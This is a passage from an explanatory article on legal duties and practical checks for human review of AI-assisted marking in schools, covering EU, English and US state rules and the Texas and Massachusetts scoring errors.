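The duty on automation bias is weaker than it sounds. The product must enable reviewers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much, and an on-screen warning might be enough. But the experiments on reviewers showed that people can keep deferring to scores after a general lesson about AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that a rule aimed at suppliers does not deal adequately with the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and that authorities will find awareness hard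 to enforce. In a school, the working conditions include the number of scripts, the deadline and whether anyone minds if a teacher disagrees with the software.

### When a person's approval counts

Schools already have duties under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are explicit consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises, and all three require safeguards. With consent or a contract, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

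A spelling quiz is unlikely to be significant enough, but a final exam that decides whether a student graduates very probably is. A reading score that puts a child into long-term support falls somewhere between, and its significance may depend on how long the placement lasts and what the child misses.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if someone has to click an "approve" button. European data protection regulators said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that human involvement must be meaningful, not token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the automated result without any real influence on it does not count as meaningful involvement.

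Suppose a teacher opens a list of 150 exam scores and approves them all in five minutes, or two seconds each. The approval times in the school's log would be evidence that the software had made the decisions, even though the school had a named reviewer and an override button. If the teacher had instead read every script for three minutes and then agreed with all 150 scores, the decisions would not be solely automated. The scores and the override rate of zero would be the same in both cases, so neither can show whether the teacher reviewed the work.

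In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it. By analogy, a school might not escape the rule on automated decisions by describing a vendor's score as advice if its teachers nearly always follow it. This is not settled for school marks, since the case concerned loans.

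The same issue arose in England in 2020, when the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, used a statistical model to adjust the grades that schools had proposed. Ofqual maintained that the model did not make automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. After protests, the government abandoned the adjusted grades within days of the A-level results, so no court decided whether that involvement was enough.

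Students may also have a right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out the AI Act's version, which covers decisions that significantly affect a student and that the school bases on a high-risk system's output. The school must explain the role of the AI and the main elements of the decision. A reasonable start would be "The software proposed 9 out of 20, and your teacher raised it to 11 after rereading question 4." AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that this right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one, so it could be useful when a teacher really did take part in the decision and the GDPR's Article 22 no longer applies. Few students can probably rely on Article 86 yet, because most products now in use are exempt until they change.

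### England

Schools in England follow UK data protection law, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made solely automated decisions easier to justify, but it also wrote "meaningful human involvement" into the law. A person must still be able to contest a significant automated decision and ask for a human to intervene.

The rules for public qualifications are stricter. Ofqual said in its 2024 policy on AI that exam boards would not comply with its regulations if they used AI as the only marker of a student's work. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main exam boards, similarly allows AI assistance with teacher-marked coursework in its 2025 guidance, but a human assessor must review the whole piece and decide the mark, regardless of the AI's result. This is much clearer than an instruction to provide "human oversight", because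 it rules out checking only the passages the software highlights.

In 2025 the Department for Education supported using AI to help mark low-stakes work such as quizzes and homework, provided that teachers check the results. This guidance is non-binding and leaves schools to decide how thorough the check should be. Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* describes the Commission's revised guidelines for teachers on AI and student data, which are also non-binding.

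### American states

Some of the most relevant American laws are older than current AI tools. Under section 49066 of California's Education Code, the teacher of a course determines each student's grade. The grade is final unless there was a clerical or mechanical mistake, fraud, bad faith or incompetence. A district must normally give the teacher a chance to explain the grade before changing it. Section 28.0214 of the Texas Education Code also makes a teacher's grade final, unless the school board finds it arbitrary, erroneous or inconsistent with the district's grading policy.

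These laws protect a teacher who overrules the software from an administrator who would rather keep the automated score. They can also work against students, because once a teacher approves an automated score without reading the essay, it becomes the teacher's grade and is difficult to overturn. A California student could plausibly claim a mechanical mistake if the software failed to read the second page of an essay, but would have a weaker case if the software scored the essay too harshly.

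Federal law gives parents only a limited right to challenge grades. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets them ask a school to correct inaccurate records, such as a 78 entered as an 87, but they cannot use the Act to dispute the judgement behind a grade.

Newer state laws often require a policy without specifying what it should contain. Ohio, for example, required school districts to adopt a policy on AI by July 2026. A district's policy can bind its teachers even though the state law sets no rule about essay marking. Washington's education department, by contrast, issued guidance in 2024 recommending that any use of AI begin with human inquiry and end with human reflection. A teacher who releases AI comments without reading them would be ignoring that advice but not necessarily breaking a law.

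### Appeals when the teacher cannot change the score

A classroom teacher can correct a homework grade but not a state test score. If a state test score seems wrong, the teacher can only ask someone else to act, and the Texas and Massachusetts cases show how much the outcome then depends on the procedure.

In Texas, concern arose over a jump in zero scores on the high-school English II test. The Dallas Morning News reported in February 2024 that about eight in ten written answers scored zero in autumn 2023, up from about a quarter that spring. Software had started doing most of the initial scoring between the two tests. The state's education agency attributed the rise to the students, since many who take the autumn test are repeating it after failing. That could explain much of the increase, so the zeros alone don't prove that the software was at fault.

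Dallas then paid for the rescoring described earlier, in which about 44% of 4,600 tests received higher scores. At $50 for each test whose score did not rise, the district would have owed about $129,000. The fee discourages appeals even when they are quite likely to succeed. An appeal costs $28 on average if it has a 44% chance of raising the score, and $45 if the chance is 10%. A district with less money, or a family paying for itself, might leave a wrong score unchallenged.

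Massachusetts had a simpler procedure. The state sends preliminary results to districts each summer and gives them time to report discrepancies. The Lowell teacher noticed the wrong scores in mid-July 2025, within that period, and alerted the principal and district leaders. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, Assistant Superintendent Wendy Crocker-Roberge found one essay score that was off by one point, another that was off by two, and the one that rose from zero to six out of seven.

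That last error was very large. The software had given the student zero out of four points for developing ideas and zero out of three for the conventions of English. Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* describes this scale, which the state uses for essays in grades 3 to 5.

The state passed the report to its testing contractor, Cognia, which investigated, had the affected essays rescored, and re-examined the scores of randomly selected batches. The state described the problem as resolved in early August. The Boston.com article mentions no charge to districts. Families usually receive full reports in the autumn, so most should have seen only the corrected scores. The state gave its public account after NBC10, a local television station, reported the error.

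The state's account of the problem's scale is confusing. It counted roughly 1,400 wrongly scored essays in 145 districts, or nearly ten per district, but called this an average of one or two students in each affected district. Unless that average refers to something else, such as schools, it makes the fault sound much smaller than it was.

| | Texas, 2024 | Massachusetts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What raised concern | Many zeros | A teacher's comparison of essays with scores |
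| What the state rechecked | Tests that a district selected | All the essays it identified as affected, plus random batches |
| Known result | About 2,000 higher scores among 4,600 Dallas tests | About 1,400 wrongly scored essays |
| Cost to the district | $50 for each score that did not rise | No reported charge |

The most important difference is what happened after the first complaint. In Massachusetts, a report about three essays led to a search for the cause, which helped students whose own teachers had noticed nothing. In Texas, rescoring corrected only the tests that somebody had chosen and paid to have rescored, so any other students whose tests had the same fault would not have benefited. A state should therefore treat an unexplained error both as one student's appeal and as a possible fault in the whole batch.

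Both procedures still depend on someone comparing the score with the work. The Lowell teacher did this in July, when many teachers are on holiday. Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people check 10% of essays might not yet be enough for such important results. New Jersey planned more human scoring on its new tests, and the contractor Cambium projected that people would score about 25% of responses, according to the education newsletter ClassCloud. Having people score a larger share should catch more errors, but students whose essays are in the other 75% still need a way to question a score.

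In England, a school can ask an exam board to review the marking of a GCSE or A-level script. The board charges a fee, which it normally refunds if the grade changes. The reviewer corrects marking errors but may not replace a reasonable mark with one they would have preferred. If boards start using AI to help with this marking, they will have to decide whether an automated judgement that a careful examiner would not have made counts as an error. The new marker should not see the first score, as in ordinary second marking.

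### What a school can show as proof

A policy stating that "a teacher reviews all AI scores" proves little if a student appeals or a regulator investigates. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, makes the same point about organisation charts. It recommends recording who reviews the output, what that person may decide, what should make them intervene, where they send a problem, and what they did when the software behaved abnormally. Applied to marking, the difference looks like this:

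| Subject | Weak proof | Better proof |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A certificate from a general AI course | Practice on this tool's known errors, with results |
| Time | A rule that teachers check everything | Hours allotted and the number of scripts |
| Override rights | A sentence in the policy | A log of changes that teachers made without needing permission |
| Accuracy | The supplier's figure | An audit of the school's own students' work, with the software version and date |
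| Appeals | An email address | A named person who can change the score, a deadline and past outcomes |

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is shorter than a school year, so a school could delete the record of a September score before a student questions the final grade in June. Keeping the full record of each override until the last date for an appeal makes more sense. The school may not need a child's voice recording for as long as it needs the written record, and data protection law requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs.

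Like an approval rate, the number of overrides in a log is weak evidence of whether reviewers catch the software's errors, so the school also needs to audit those errors and test how many its reviewers catch. Without these checks, a school with trained reviewers, working override buttons and complete logs could still not know how many students get the wrong score.
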